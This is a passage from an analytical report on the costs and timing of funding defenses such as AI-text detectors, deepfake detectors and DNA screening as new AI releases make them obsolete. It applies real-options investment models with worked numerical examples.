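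This estimate assumes that somebody retrains the detector after every release, so λ counts the occasions when routine retraining isn't enough. A detector that nobody updates would probably fail sooner. The estimate also treats the 20 versions as independent trials, although three of them are variants of GPT-5.6 released on the same day.

The release pace is uncertain too. From September 2024 to August 2026, the three vendors averaged about nine versions a year, which would give 13 months instead of 11. But Nakajima and Mizuno didn't test models from Anthropic or Google, which authors also use, so a journal faces more releases than the study counted. Training on more vendors' models may not help much. A detector trained on all 11 versions from the three vendors that preceded GPT-5 caught 26.7% of GPT-5's rewrites, compared with 26.6% for one trained only on OpenAI's earlier models.

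A record without failures can also be weak evidence. The detectors in this study survived all four updates to Qwen, but a detector with a 50% risk of failing at each release would survive four in a row about 6% of the time.

DNA screening has no comparable record. To estimate λ, developers would have to run a screening program against protein design tools in the order the tools appeared.

### From one drop to a half-life

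The deepfake study by Richings and colleagues contains no series of releases to count, only a fall in the catch rate from 98.7% to 64.2% between two datasets. If a detector loses the same percentage of its remaining catch rate every month, its half-life is

half-life = gap × ln 2 / ln(98.7 / 64.2)

The half-life is about 10 months using the paper's stated six-month gap, or about 13 months using the eight months between the datasets' actual dates.

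For a user who needs a high catch rate, a detector stops being good enough long before its half-life. On the same assumption, the catch rate would fall below 90% after 1.3 months with the shorter gap or 1.7 months with the longer one.

However, two measurements can't show that the decay was steady, because many different paths pass through both of them. Three examples, taking the gap as eight months, are:

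| Assumed path | Catch rate falls below 90% after | Catch rate after 16 months |
|---|---|---|
| The same percentage lost every month | 1.7 months | 42% |
| The same number of points lost every month | 2.0 months | 30% |
| One sudden drop | Anything up to 8 months | 64%, unless another drop follows |

All three fit the data perfectly. A third measurement, at 16 months, would help to tell them apart.

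The sudden drop is quite plausible here because the older training data contained no avatars. If the detector still caught 98.7% of the other fakes, it would have to catch about 32% of the avatars to reach 64.2% overall. The decline would then have affected only platforms that receive avatars, which would have lost most of their protection against them as soon as they began to arrive. A funder can reasonably conclude from this study that eight months is too long to wait before retesting a deepfake detector, but the half-life itself is too speculative to put in a budget.

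### Why age and general progress are poor guides

Newer AI output is not always harder to detect, so a funder can't rely on a model's release date as a warning. In *LLMTrace*, Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues (2025) tested two detectors that mark which passages came from a model, using English and Russian documents that mix human and AI writing. One detector's F1 score rose by 0.11 for each year later a model was released, so passages from newer models were easier to find. The other detector showed a weaker trend in the same direction, which could be chance.

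Tolstykh and colleagues don't think that being new makes a model easier to detect. The oldest models in their test were also small open models that rarely appeared in the detectors' training data. Both detectors had F1 scores below 0.5 on models with at most 8 billion parameters, compared with more than 0.8 on the leading closed models. These figures are rough because only 32 test documents came from the small models, but size and rarity in the training data explain the difference better than age does.

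This finding is limited evidence of how long a detector will last, because the detectors had trained on output from the same collection of models. The study doesn't show how they would do on models released later. In a separate experiment, Tolstykh and colleagues left one model family at a time out of the training data, and F1 on that family fell by about 0.01 at most. But the omitted models were of the same generation as those in the training data, and one of them, a version of DeepSeek-R1, was built on Qwen, whose models were still in the training data. Broad training data evidently helps against an unfamiliar model of the same generation, but it might help much less against the next generation.

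General measures of AI progress don't predict how long a defense will last either. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It calls this the model's time horizon. The tasks mostly involve software. A model can get much better at them while keeping the vocabulary habits that a text detector relies on, and a less capable model can have unfamiliar habits. In Nakajima and Mizuno's study, detection collapsed most severely on Muse-Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta designed to run on a user's own device. Detectors trained on earlier OpenAI models still worked fairly well on every version from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6.

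It isn't clear whether better models are harder to detect. Yu and colleagues think they are, partly because both of their leading detectors did worse on Claude 3 Opus than on the smaller Claude 3 Haiku. Tolstykh and colleagues found that models with higher ratings in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, were slightly easier to detect, but they caution that the highest-rated models were also the best represented in the training data. Because the evidence conflicts, no formula could convert a doubling in time horizons into months of detector life.

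Progress can still shorten a defense's service life indirectly, by increasing the number of releases a year or giving opponents better tools for disguising fakes. A funder can measure both directly. For DNA screening, the relevant measure is how well protein design tools can change a sequence without destroying its function, which a software benchmark doesn't test.

### What a renewal costs

Renewing a defense requires new examples, retraining, re-testing and redeployment. Platform costs, such as salaries and a system for collecting samples, are additional and continue whether or not the defense fails.

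Defenders can easily generate new examples if they can run the new model. Nakajima and Mizuno trained each detector on 3,164 human abstracts and one rewrite of each, and the models returned usable text for all but 47 of 92,000 requests. If the faking tool is private, defenders have to collect its output as it circulates, and Richings and colleagues expect this to be the bottleneck in responding to a new kind of deepfake. *Fleet* (2026) proposes adapting detectors of AI images with only a few examples, which would help most when the tool is private.

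For retraining, the main choice is how much old material to include. Pellegrini, Pandolfini and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors*, compared several strategies on AI-GenBench. The results for the detector built on DINOv2 were:

| Update strategy | AUC on the next group | AUC on earlier groups | Average computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on everything, starting from the previous detector | 0.946 | 0.993 | 100% |
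| Retrain on everything, starting from the original DINOv2 | 0.912 | 0.978 | About 100% |
| Train on the new group only | 0.917 | 0.962 | 23% |
| Add 10,000 stored images | 0.924 | 0.981 | 30% |
| Add 20,000 stored images | 0.928 | 0.986 | 36% |
| Add a shrinking share of each older group ("harmonic replay") | 0.934 | 0.987 | 43% |

Harmonic replay keeps all of a generator's training images at first, then half, then a third, and so on. Across four kinds of detector, it took 43% as much training as full retraining, and AUC on the next group was 0.009 lower on average. The saving grew as old material accumulated, with harmonic replay taking 75% as much training as full retraining at the first update and 26% at the eighth. Training on the new group alone took even less, but smaller detectors then performed much worse on earlier groups. One had an AUC of 0.82 on those groups, compared with 0.92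 after full retraining.

On AI-GenBench, starting afresh did worse than building on the previous detector. This seems to contradict Richings and colleagues, who got better results from a fresh start once they had enough new examples, but the AI-GenBench comparison may be unfair to the fresh start. Every strategy made one pass through its data at each update, so a detector that kept its old weights had seen the older images many more times. A fresh start lowered AUC by about 0.03 on average, and in a separate test, four passes instead of one raised AUC by slightly more. A developer who starts afresh should therefore train for longer before concluding that the old weights are better.

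Retraining detectors of this size takes little computing. All nine rounds of full retraining took 26 hours on one consumer graphics card. If the time grows in proportion to the number of images, the last round took about five hours, and harmonic replay would have saved less than four hours of that. A funder may gain more by asking how the developer prepares the training images. Replacing heavy distortions with milder ones and repeated compression, which imitate what happens to pictures shared online, raised the average AUC from 0.90 to 0.93 without increasing the computing needed for training.

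Re-testing a detector requires three sets of material that its developer hasn't used for training: fakes from the new model, fakes from older models and recent genuine items. The fees can be modest. Desai and colleagues reported a price of $376 per thousand documents for Pangram, so checking 300 human texts and 100 AI texts would cost about $150. Finding 300 recent texts that are certainly human could easily cost more.

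None of these studies measured the cost of redeployment, which includes installing the new version, setting a new threshold, retraining staff and possibly changing written rules. Buyers may also have to pay more for the new version, as Pangram's customers did with version 4.

### Harm between failure and repair

A failed defense does harm until someone repairs it, and this can cost more than the renewal itself. The expected cost of failures in a year is roughly

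λ × (renewal cost + monthly harm × (months to notice + months to repair))

Suppose a journal receives 40 manuscripts a month written with a new model, and its detector's catch rate on them falls from 95% to 5%. The journal then misses 36 more of them each month. If it tests the detector every three months, it will notice the drop after about six and a half weeks on average. If the repair takes another ten weeks, as Pangram's update did after GPT-5.4, each failure lets through about 137 extra manuscripts. At 1.1 failures a year (λ), that is about 150 manuscripts a year. Testing within a week of every major release would reduce the yearly total to about 100.

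Noticing a failure early helps more if the journal has a fallback to use during the repair. If editors switched to questioning authors as soon as they knew of the failure, and this worked as well as the detector had, extra manuscripts would get through only before the failure was noticed. That would be about 59 a year if the journal tested the detector every three months, and about nine if it tested within a week of each release.

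## When fast obsolescence is a reason to wait

Suppose a detector averts $6 million of losses a year while it works, costs $4 million to build and lasts six months on average. A funder who builds it once gets about $3 million of protection, for a net loss of about $1 million. The short life is a good reason to reject the detector but not to delay it, because building it next year would lose money too unless something changes in the meantime.

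Waiting can be worthwhile if the funder knows when the next damaging release will come, if an uncertainty is about to clear up, or if a cheaper or longer-lived detector is on its way.

### What a single build is worth

The value of building a defense once is

value = b/(r + λ) − K

Here b is the yearly benefit, the losses the defense averts in a year if it works all year, and K is the cost of building it. The discount rate r is how much less a benefit counts for each year it is delayed, and the obsolescence rate λ is the expected number of failures per year.

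If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance that the defense still works after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*), and a dollar received then is worth e^(−r*t*) dollars today. Multiplying the benefit b by both factors and summing over all future dates gives b/(r + λ).

Obsolescence therefore acts like a very high interest rate. An average life of six months means a λ of 2, so with a discount rate of 5%, the funder discounts the benefit at 205% a year. The detector's protection is worth $6 million/2.05, or $2.93 million, which is $1.07 million less than it costs to build. It would break even if it averted $8.2 million of harm a year, cost $2.93 million, or lasted a little over eight months on average.

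### Why a short life alone does not reward waiting

Suppose that failures occur at a constant rate and that b, K and λ will be the same whenever the funder builds. Waiting *T* years then only multiplies the value of the build by e^(−r*T*). The funder should therefore build today if the value is positive and never build if it is negative, because waiting would shrink the loss but not avoid it.

If the failure rate is constant, a detector built three months from now is exactly as likely to break soon after launch as one built today, so waiting does not reduce the risk of buying one just before it breaks.

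Delay costs little in this calculation. If the detector averted $10 million in harm a year, building it now would be worth $0.88 million and building it in a year would be worth $0.84 million. Waiting loses only about $40,000 because the funder builds once either way, so the six months of protection come later but are no shorter. The calculation suits a single grant against a threat that will last for decades. It understates the cost of delay if the threat will peak this year, or if the funder could build again after each failure and would lose the protection for good by waiting.

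### When the next release has a date

A constant failure rate is also a poor description when the funder can predict the failure. Suppose a new model will arrive in three months and is certain to make the detector useless, requiring a full rebuild. Building now adds $4 million in costs for three months of protection worth $1.5 million, since the funder will have to pay for the post-release version anyway. If that version then works for a year, a funder who waits spends $4 million to avert $6 million in losses, while one who builds both times spends $8 million to avert $7.5 million.

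The case for waiting is weaker if the detector might survive. With a probability *p* that the release breaks it, building now adds an expected cost of *p* × $4 million, because a detector that survives needs no rebuild. Leaving aside a little interest, the funder should build now if

b × time until the release > *p* × K

In the example, this means building now if *p* is below 37.5%. In Nakajima and Mizuno's record of text detectors, a journal that needed a catch rate of 85% would have seen failures at 10% of releases. At that rate, building now adds $0.4 million in expected costs and averts $1.5 million in losses. Over the same releases, a journal that needed 95.4% would have seen failures at 55%. It should wait, because building now would add $2.2 million in expected costs, more than the losses averted.

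Release dates are seldom certain, but buying is safer at some times than at others. Hagspiel, Huisman and Nunes (2010), in *Optimal Technology Adoption when the Arrival Rate of New Technologies Changes*, give the example of someone shopping for an MP3 player, who knows that Apple won't replace an iPod it has only just released. In their model, new technologies arrive at one rate right after a release and at a different rate later. In the published version (2015), the best time to buy differs significantly from what a constant rate would imply. More uncertainty about when the rate will change makes firms invest sooner, whereas uncertainty usually delays investment.

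Their buyer is waiting for a better product, whereas a defender worries that a new release will break its current defense. The advice to buy early in a quiet period still holds, and it is most useful for a defense against one company's product, such as a particular voice-cloning tool. A journal that receives text from many models has few quiet periods, because when many vendors release on separate schedules, their combined releases again arrive at close to a constant rate.

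### When waiting will bring news

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, illustrates the value of waiting for news with the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the factory's expected revenue is worth $1,100 today, so a company that builds now can expect to gain $300. If it instead waits a year and builds only if the price goes up, it can expect to gain $386 in today's money.

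Waiting is better because the company avoids owning a factory if widgets end up selling for $50, though it gives up a year of revenue. If the factory cost less than $642, the lost revenue would matter more and the company should build at once. It should also build at once if the chance of a price rise were above 88%, because the news would then rarely change its decision.

A funder may not know how long a tailored defense will last. Suppose the $4 million detector is equally likely to have an average life of two years or three months. Building it gains $6.9 million in the first case and loses $2.5 million in the second, so a funder who builds now gains $2.2 million on average. If a test in four months will show which case is true, a funder who waits and builds only if the longer life is confirmed can expect to gain $3.4 million.

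Most tests will resolve less uncertainty than this. Even after 20 releases, the average life of Nakajima and Mizuno's detectors was still very uncertain, and one more release would only move the estimated failure rate from 10% to either 9.5% or 14.3%. A funder can learn from a single release whether the detector survives it, which may well be worth a short wait, but learning the long-run failure rate would take years.

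*The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe 2002) surveys models in which a firm gradually learns whether a technology is any good. In a 1982 model by Richard Jensen, the firm receives free signals, updates its estimate of how likely the technology is to be profitable, and adopts once the estimate passes a certain level. A run of misleading signals can still lead it to adopt a bad technology. In later models, signals cost money, as tests of a detector do, and the firm should stop buying them and reject the technology if its estimate falls to a second, lower level. A funder who keeps commissioning evaluations of a doubtful detector could set a similar limit.

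In a model by Marco Mariotti that Hoppe describes, the first firm to adopt a technology reveals its quality to all the rest, so every firm prefers another to go first, and it may be that none ever adopts. Universities deciding whether to buy a detector are in a similar position, because each can sensibly wait for another's results. They would probably do better to share the cost of one test than to wait for one of them to go first.

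### When a better defense is coming

A funder who has rejected a detector should reconsider if its cost falls or its expected life grows. A 30% price cut would turn the $1.07 million loss in the example into a gain of about $0.13 million. *Quasi-analytical solution of an investment problem with decreasing investment cost* (Nunes, Oliveira and Pimentel, 2019) studies a firm whose investment cost drops by a fixed proportion at each randomly timed innovation. They find that more frequent innovations can either delay investment or bring it forward. A firm that expects a cut has a reason to wait, but the cut can make investing worthwhile immediately when it comes.

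General-purpose models have become a much cheaper alternative to dedicated detectors, but Pangram raised its price with version 4, so a funder shouldn't assume that the next version of a detector will cost less.

A better successor can be a reason to wait even if today's detector is worth building. Suppose today's version lasts a year on average, and a version that lasts two years will be available in six months at the same price. Building today's version once is worth $1.7 million, while the later version is worth $6.7 million in today's money, so a funder who can afford only one should wait. Hoppe reports a similar result from a 1984 model by Yves Balcer and Steven Lippman, in which merely announcing a new discovery can delay adoption of the current technology.

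Grenadier and Weiss (1997), in *Investment in technological innovations*, study a firm facing a sequence of innovations that vary in timing and profitability. The firm can follow one of four strategies: buy every version, buy one and keep it, skip the current version and buy the next ("leapfrog"), or wait for the next version and then buy the older one ("laggard"). According to *Effects of ambiguity on innovation strategies*, which builds on the same model, leapfrog and laggard strategies dominate when innovation is rapid.

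Skipping a version makes sense for detectors, but buying an old one usually doesn't. Last year's detector may miss most of the text from this year's models, whereas a machine tool still cuts metal after a better one appears. Grenadier and Weiss also assume that firms learn from what they adopt and so get better at using later innovations, which is a reason not to skip versions. A journal that has run one detector, for example, will have staff who know how to test the next. A company that sells detectors has another reason. *Investment in Technological Innovations under Rivalry and Uncertainty* (Chronopoulos and Tsekrekos, 2015) finds that when two firms compete, buying every version is always the best of the strategies compared.

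Farzin, Huisman and Kort (1998), in *Optimal Timing of Technology Adoption*, found that a firm uncertain about the speed and size of future improvements should adopt later than a simple comparison of benefits and costs would suggest. They also concluded that a firm allowed several switches should use the simple comparison for all but the last. Chronopoulos and Tsekrekos report that Ulrich Doraszelski later found an error in this analysis. With the error corrected, a firm that can switch any limited number of times should still wait until the benefits more than cover the costs.

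For a funder with money for three detectors, the correction means that each purchase still uses up one of the valuable remaining chances to buy a better detector. However, Farzin and colleagues assume that technology only improves. Their model can help the funder decide whether to wait for a better detector, but it leaves out the possibility that an AI release breaks a detector the funder already owns.

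### The waiting premium

Waiting can also be worthwhile when no news is due, because the benefit of a defense keeps changing. The damage from fake videos might double next year or fade as people stop believing them. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, worked out how large the benefit should be before making an irreversible investment is better than waiting. They begin with a government considering a canal through the Everglades. It can delay the canal and still build it later, but it can't restore the park once it has built the canal, so the benefits should exceed the costs by some margin before it starts digging. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made this approach standard in a 1994 textbook.

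To apply it to a defense, suppose that b follows a driftless random walk in proportional terms, meaning that it changes by unpredictable percentages and the best forecast of its future level is today's level. The volatility σ is the standard deviation of the yearly percentage changes. The funder can build only once but can choose when.

The funder has to choose a trigger b\*, the level of benefit at which to build. Building at the trigger yields b\*/(r + λ) − K, but the benefit may take years to get there and may never do so. On average, this reduces the value of the payoff today by a factor of (b/b\*)^β, where

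β = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²)

A higher trigger gives a larger payoff and a longer wait. The best compromise is

b\* = [β/(β − 1)] × (r + λ) × K

The last two terms, (r + λ) × K, are the break-even benefit for a single build. The waiting premium is β/(β − 1), the factor by which the benefit must exceed that level. With a discount rate of 5% and a volatility of 40%, β is 1.435 and the premium is 3.30. For a defense that costs $4 million, this gives:

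| λ | Average life | Break-even benefit a year | Build once the benefit reaches | b\*/K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unlimited | $0.2 million | $0.66 million | 0.165 |
| 0.2 | Five years | $1.0 million | $3.3 million | 0.82 |
| 2 | Six months | $8.2 million | $27.0 million | 6.76 |

The premium is the same in every row because faster obsolescence reduces the detector's value by the same proportion whenever the funder builds it, and a detector can't fail before it is built. The thresholds differ by a factor of 41 because the break-even benefit does. Fast obsolescence raises the threshold by making the defense less valuable, while the premium for waiting comes entirely from the uncertainty about b.

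At $6 million a year, the detector in the example is far below its threshold. Building it today would lose $1.07 million, but the right to build it later is worth about $1.06 million. Pindyck describes a comparable case in the mid-1980s, when oil prices had fallen and become harder to predict. Oil companies paid more than ever for the right to drill but spent less on drilling.

A funder who follows this rule may never build anything. On these assumptions, a benefit of $6 million has only a 22% chance of ever reaching $27 million. McDonald and Siegel mention in a footnote that the trigger may never be reached when volatility is high relative to growth. This is unremarkable for a private investor, but a public funder who intends to act on a threat would probably leave it unaddressed for good.

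The numbers also depend on volatility, which nobody has measured. None of the detector studies estimates the yearly losses a detector averts, let alone how much those losses fluctuate. If volatility is 20% instead of 40%, the premium falls to 1.86 and the threshold for the six-month detector falls to $15.3 million. McDonald and Siegel's rule of thumb is to wait until benefits are twice the cost if there is no drift and the variance (σ²) equals the discount rate. A funder can use the model to justify a margin of perhaps two or three times break-even, but not a more precise figure.

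Expecting the threat to grow makes the funder wait longer, because the funder has only one build and does better to save it for when the stakes are higher. If b tends to rise by 2% a year, the premium increases to 5.0 and the threshold for the six-month detector to about $41 million. These results depend heavily on the assumption of a single build, which suits a one-off grant or a legislature that will vote on the subject once in a decade. A funder who can rebuild after a failure, especially cheaply, needs a much smaller benefit to justify starting.

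The premium also disappears if the funder can't wait. Pindyck notes that the ordinary comparison of benefits and costs is correct when the choice is to invest today or never. A government agency whose budget lapses at the end of the year nearly faces that choice, and should build the defense if the benefit exceeds break-even.

### Gradual wear and sudden failure

Economists have studied a similar problem with equipment that wears out. *How economic depreciation shapes the relationship of uncertainty with investments' size & timing* (Huberts and Rossi Silveira, 2023) models a monopolist that can invest only once and chooses when to invest and how much equipment to buy. The equipment loses a constant percentage of its capacity each year. In the model, faster depreciation always raises the level of demand at which the firm should invest.

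Depreciation also changes the effect of uncertainty. More uncertainty makes the option to invest more valuable, though strong depreciation dampens this effect. When demand becomes less predictable, firms also raise their threshold for investing, and the increase is larger for a firm whose equipment wears out quickly.

The simpler formula for a defense behaves the same way. Raising volatility from 20% to 40% increases the threshold by about $0.3 million a year for a permanent $4 million defense and by nearly $12 million a year for a six-month defense. The two increases are the same in percentage terms. More money therefore depends on a funder's guess about volatility when defenses are short-lived, even though the option to build is worth less.

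Some of the firm's responses don't apply to detectors. When equipment wears out gradually, a firm that invests immediately buys extra capacity to make up for later losses, which Huberts and Rossi Silveira call the buffer effect. The effect vanishes when they assume instead that the equipment works perfectly for a fixed time and then fails completely. Similarly, buying twice as many licenses for a detector doesn't help against a model it can't recognize. Even with sudden failure, a shorter life still raises the investment threshold, so that result doesn't depend on gradual wear.

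### When the opportunity can disappear too

All these thresholds assume that a new AI model makes the detector useless but that the funder can still build another kind later. The funder may lose that chance if AI text becomes so similar to human text that no classifier can tell them apart, or if a platform closes before anyone has built a defense for it.

McDonald and Siegel also cover this case, using the example of an inventor whose product may become worthless, before or after launch, because someone else introduces a better or cheaper one. The value of the investment then drops to zero, and the option to invest is lost. In the formula for β, the discount rate r becomes r + λ, because someone who waits risks losing the chance to invest.

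If every failure of the six-month detector also made it impossible to build a replacement, the premium would be 1.22 instead of 3.30, and the funder should build once the benefit reached about $10 million a year instead of $27 million. The break-even level would still be $8.2 million, so the detector would remain a bad investment at $6 million a year.

A funder should estimate separately how often new AI models break a detector and how likely detection is to become impossible. The evidence on text and deepfakes points mostly to the first problem, which retraining can fix, so waiting for a better detector has so far carried little risk of detection becoming impossible in the meantime.

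### Harm during the wait

The obvious objection to waiting is that people get hurt in the meantime. Hoppe mentions that US steelmakers took 15 years to begin adopting the basic oxygen furnace, a major advance developed in 1949. Those companies bore most of the cost of their delay, but when a funder puts off a screen for dangerous DNA orders, the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision.

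The formulas account for this if b includes everyone's losses. A journal might count only the editors' time that a detector saves and leave out the losses to honest authors whose place goes to a fabricated paper and to doctors who rely on that paper. In the example, another $2.2 million a year in such losses would raise the benefit from $6 million to the break-even level.

Permanent harm adds much more to b. If a year without protection causes damage that costs *c* dollars every year afterwards, the present value of that damage is *c*/r. Suppose each unprotected year permanently adds $200,000 a year to the cost of verifying documents. At a 5% discount rate, preventing that is worth $4 million, so b rises from $6 million to $10 million. Building the detector once would then gain $0.88 million instead of losing $1.07 million.

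The calculation counts a rare disaster as its yearly probability times its cost. If a DNA screen lowered the yearly chance of a $30 billion outbreak by one in a thousand, that would add $30 million to b. If the screen had the same cost and service life as the detector, its benefit would exceed even the $27 million threshold, and the funder should build it immediately. Caution favored delaying the Everglades canal because building it would do permanent damage, but it favors building the screen because delay risks permanent damage from an outbreak.

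Such estimates are easy to inflate, because hardly anyone can tell a one-in-a-thousand reduction from a one-in-ten-thousand reduction, and the smaller one would add only $3 million. The benefit should also include only harm that the defense would avert. If one DNA company turns a customer away, the customer may find another that doesn't screen, so the averted harm can be a small part of the total.

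The case for waiting also depends on what the funder would do in the meantime. If editors can avert $4 million of the $6 million in yearly losses by questioning suspicious authors, a detector that replaces the questioning adds only $2 million a year, plus the cost of the questioning. A decent stopgap lowers b because it makes waiting safer.

Harm with a deadline is different, because protection that arrives late is worthless. Suppose an election falls in the three months before the release that will make the detector obsolete, and the detector would prevent $5 million of damage before the vote. Building it for $4 million is then worthwhile, even though the funder knows when it will stop working.

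## When fast obsolescence favors small, repeated commitments

Most funders can build a defense more than once. A journal whose detector fails can buy or train another, or stop if the threat has faded by then. A defense that lasts six months on average therefore commits its buyer for about six months, and the buyer can use anything learned in the meantime to make the next decision. A funder who can build only once has to choose the moment carefully, because building today uses up the chance to build when the threat is worse.

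Information about the distant future matters less when buying a defense with a short life, although the short life does not make the defense itself a better purchase. The state of the threat in five years hardly affects whether a six-month defense is worth buying, but it matters a great deal for a permanent one.

### The threshold when rebuilding is allowed

Take the model of a single build, with yearly benefit b and volatility σ, but let the funder rebuild at cost K after every failure. Now compare two funders who face the same threat, one with a working defense and one without. The protected funder is better off by b a year. When the defense fails, both are in the same position and the advantage is gone. Since failures arrive at rate λ, the value of the advantage, D, is discounted at r + λ:

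(r + λ)D = b + ½σ²b²D″

The last term, in which D″ is the second derivative of D with respect to b, accounts for the random changes in b. Below the level of benefit at which the unprotected funder would build, the solution is

D = b/(r + λ) − C × b^β, where β = ½ + √(¼ + 2(r + λ)/σ²)

The first part of D is the value of protection until the next failure. The second part, where C is a constant, allows for the chance that b rises and the other funder builds too, which would narrow the gap between them.

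Building makes sense once D reaches K. Above that point an unprotected funder builds immediately, so a working defense is worth exactly K and D stops rising. Setting D = K and its slope to zero at the trigger b\* gives

b\* = [β/(β − 1)] × (r + λ) × K

This looks just like the formula for a single build, but β now depends on r + λ instead of r alone. With a discount rate of 5% and a volatility of 40%, the results are:

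| λ | Average life | Waiting premium | b\*/K | Threshold for a $4 million defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unlimited | 3.30 | 0.165 | $0.66 million a year |
| 0.2 | Five years | 1.75 | 0.44 | $1.75 million a year |
| 2 | Six months | 1.22 | 2.50 | $10.0 million a year |

Faster obsolescence still raises the threshold, because a defense that works for six months has to earn back its cost in that time. But the value of waiting makes up only 18% of the threshold for the six-month defense, compared with 70% for the permanent one.

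The premium was also 1.22 when each failure destroys the chance to build again. In both cases, today's choice stops mattering at the next failure, either because the funder can start afresh or because nobody can build again.

The funder's guesses about the future also matter less with rebuilding. Assuming a volatility of 20% instead of 40% lowers the six-month defense's threshold from $27.0 million to $15.3 million for a single build, but only from $10.0 million to $9.1 million with rebuilding. A volatility of 80% raises the rebuilding threshold only to $12.1 million. Expected growth in the threat is a strong reason to delay a single build, but it has almost no effect with rebuilding. If b tends to grow by 2% a year, the rebuilding threshold is $9.9 million.

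None of this makes the detector in the running example worth funding. It costs $4 million and averts $6 million a year, and if every replacement costs another $4 million, the funder loses money each time.

### What happens with a fixed lifetime

The formula assumes that failures come at random. *An Optimal Multiple Stopping Approach to Infrastructure Investment Decisions* (Dahlgren and Leung, 2015) finds much the same pattern for equipment with a fixed lifetime. The paper examines whether small, mass-produced machines that wear out quickly could compete with large power plants and refineries. In its main example, a machine lasts five years and breaks even at an output price of 0.33. A firm that can invest only once should wait for a price of 0.85, about 2.6 times the break-even price, while one that can keep replacing the machine should start at 0.44, about 1.3 times.

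The difference between investing once and investing repeatedly was large for lifetimes under two years and small for those over 20. For lifetimes of five to 15 years, the right to make even one or two later investments noticeably changed the first decision, which is encouraging for a funder who can't promise endless renewals. Shorter lifetimes raised the threshold in every case, as they did in Huberts and Rossi Silveira's model, where a firm can repeatedly top up its worn equipment at a fixed cost.

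Dahlgren and Leung also found that a small machine lasting 2.5 years was preferable to a large one lasting 25 years if it cost half as much. Adding up the discounted replacement costs alone suggests that it would have to cost less than a quarter as much. They attribute the difference to flexibility, but some of it must come from speed, because the small machine starts working after 0.3 years and the large one after five, and the simple calculation leaves out these delays.

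A funder who wants a simpler rule could just compare benefits and costs. Malchow-Moeller and Thorsen (2000), in *Investment under Uncertainty*, argue that when investment opportunities recur, this generally works better than the single-build rule, which assumes only one opportunity. The table above supports their argument for short-lived defenses. For the six-month defense, the simple rule gives a break-even threshold of $8.2 million, not far below the correct $10.0 million, while the single-build rule gives nearly three times the correct figure. The two rules are about equally wrong for a five-year defense, and the single-build rule is exactly right for a permanent one.

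### Platform cost and renewal cost

The calculation so far counts the full $4 million after every failure, which is usually too pessimistic. Much of the first payment goes to the platform, including staff and sample collection, which remains usable when a new AI model breaks the classifier. The patches to DNA screening, for example, left the databases and ordering systems in place.

Suppose $3.5 million of the $4 million pays for the platform and $0.5 million for the first version of the detector. Each later version then costs k = $0.5 million. Without renewals, the first version still loses $1.07 million, but one renewal adds about $2.4 million in today's money, making the overall gain roughly $1.3 million. The funder accepts a modest loss on the first version in return for the right to buy later ones at $0.5 million each.

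Siddiqui (2012), in *Valuing Managerial Flexibility in Technology R&D*, provides a way to work out when to start. Siddiqui's firm pays once to set up a product and a research laboratory, and then pays a smaller amount for each upgrade that the laboratory delivers. The upgrades improve the product, whereas renewing a detector only restores it. If the improvement is set to zero and renewals are immediate, the firm's entry rule becomes

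b\* = [β/(β − 1)] × (rK + λk)

Here rK is the interest on the start-up cost, $0.2 million a year, and λk is the average yearly bill for renewals, $1 million. This version of β uses r alone, since the funder is committing to a program that never ends, and so the full premium of 3.30 applies. The threshold is still far lower than before:

| Arrangement for the six-month detector | Start once the yearly benefit reaches |
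|---|---|
| One build and no replacement | $27.0 million |
| A full $4 million rebuild after each failure | $10.0 million |
| $4 million to start, then $0.5 million renewals forever | $4.0 million |
| The same, with renewals that the funder can pause and resume freely | $2.3 million |

At $6 million a year, the funder should reject the first two arrangements for now and start either of the other two immediately. All four arrangements have the same detector, service life and threat.

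The last row is optimistic because it assumes that an idle platform costs nothing and stays ready for use, when in practice the staff would find other jobs. If the assumption held, a funder who already owned the platform should renew whenever the benefit was above $1.25 million a year, which is well below the level that justifies starting. A sensible funder may therefore keep renewing a defense that it would no longer set up.

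The ordering is the same in Siddiqui's own numbers, though the differences are smaller. With a set-up cost of 100 and a volatility of 30%, the firm should enter at a yearly revenue of about 11.5 if it will get only one upgrade, and at 9.7 if the upgrades never end. If it can also pause and restart its research for free, it should enter at 8.4.

### What a renewable defense returns in a year

For a budget, a yearly average is more useful than a threshold. Let S be the average service life in years and d the renewal delay, which runs from the moment the defense fails until the new version works and so includes the time before anyone notices. One full cycle lasts S + d years, averts bS of harm and costs k. The average net return is therefore

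(bS − k)/(S + d) a year

The formula holds even if individual versions last much longer or shorter than average. It leaves out interest and the cost of the platform. With b at $6 million a year and S at six months, it gives:

| Renewal cost | Renewal delay | Net return a year |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | One month | $4.3 million |
| $0.5 million | Six months | $2.5 million |
| $4 million | One month | −$1.7 million |

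In the first case, the return would cover the $3.5 million platform in about ten months, and over three years the program would gain roughly $9 million. Yearly spending on the platform reduces the return, so if salaries and sample collection cost $1 million a year, the return falls to $3.3 million a year.

Renewal pays off when bS exceeds k, which in the example means each version has to last at least a month to earn back its $0.5 million. The delay doesn't affect whether renewal is worthwhile, but it does affect how much of the time the user is protected, which is 86% with a one-month delay and 50% with a six-month delay. Once renewals are fairly cheap, a funder gains more from speeding them up than from making them cheaper still. Cutting the delay from six months to one adds $1.8 million a year, while halving the renewal cost with a one-month delay adds only $0.4 million.

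### The release due in three months

When renewals are cheap, building the detector now is worthwhile even if a new AI model is certain to break it in three months, which reverses the earlier advice. If the platform survives the release, the funder has to pay only for a renewal instead of a full rebuild. Building now therefore adds $0.5 million for the renewal and about $50,000 in interest from paying for the platform three months early, but it provides $1.5 million of protection, leaving the funder almost $1 million ahead. Building immediately is worthwhile as long as the release is more than about a month away.

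The release might also ruin the platform. Suppose the new model made text classifiers useless, and the journal had to switch to signed records of how each manuscript was written. The staff might stay, but the sample collection and the software would lose most of their value. If the journal has a chance *q* of having to spend the whole $4 million again, building now adds an expected cost of $0.5 million + *q* × $3.5 million. Ignoring interest, this is less than the $1.5 million of protection as long as *q* is below about 29%.

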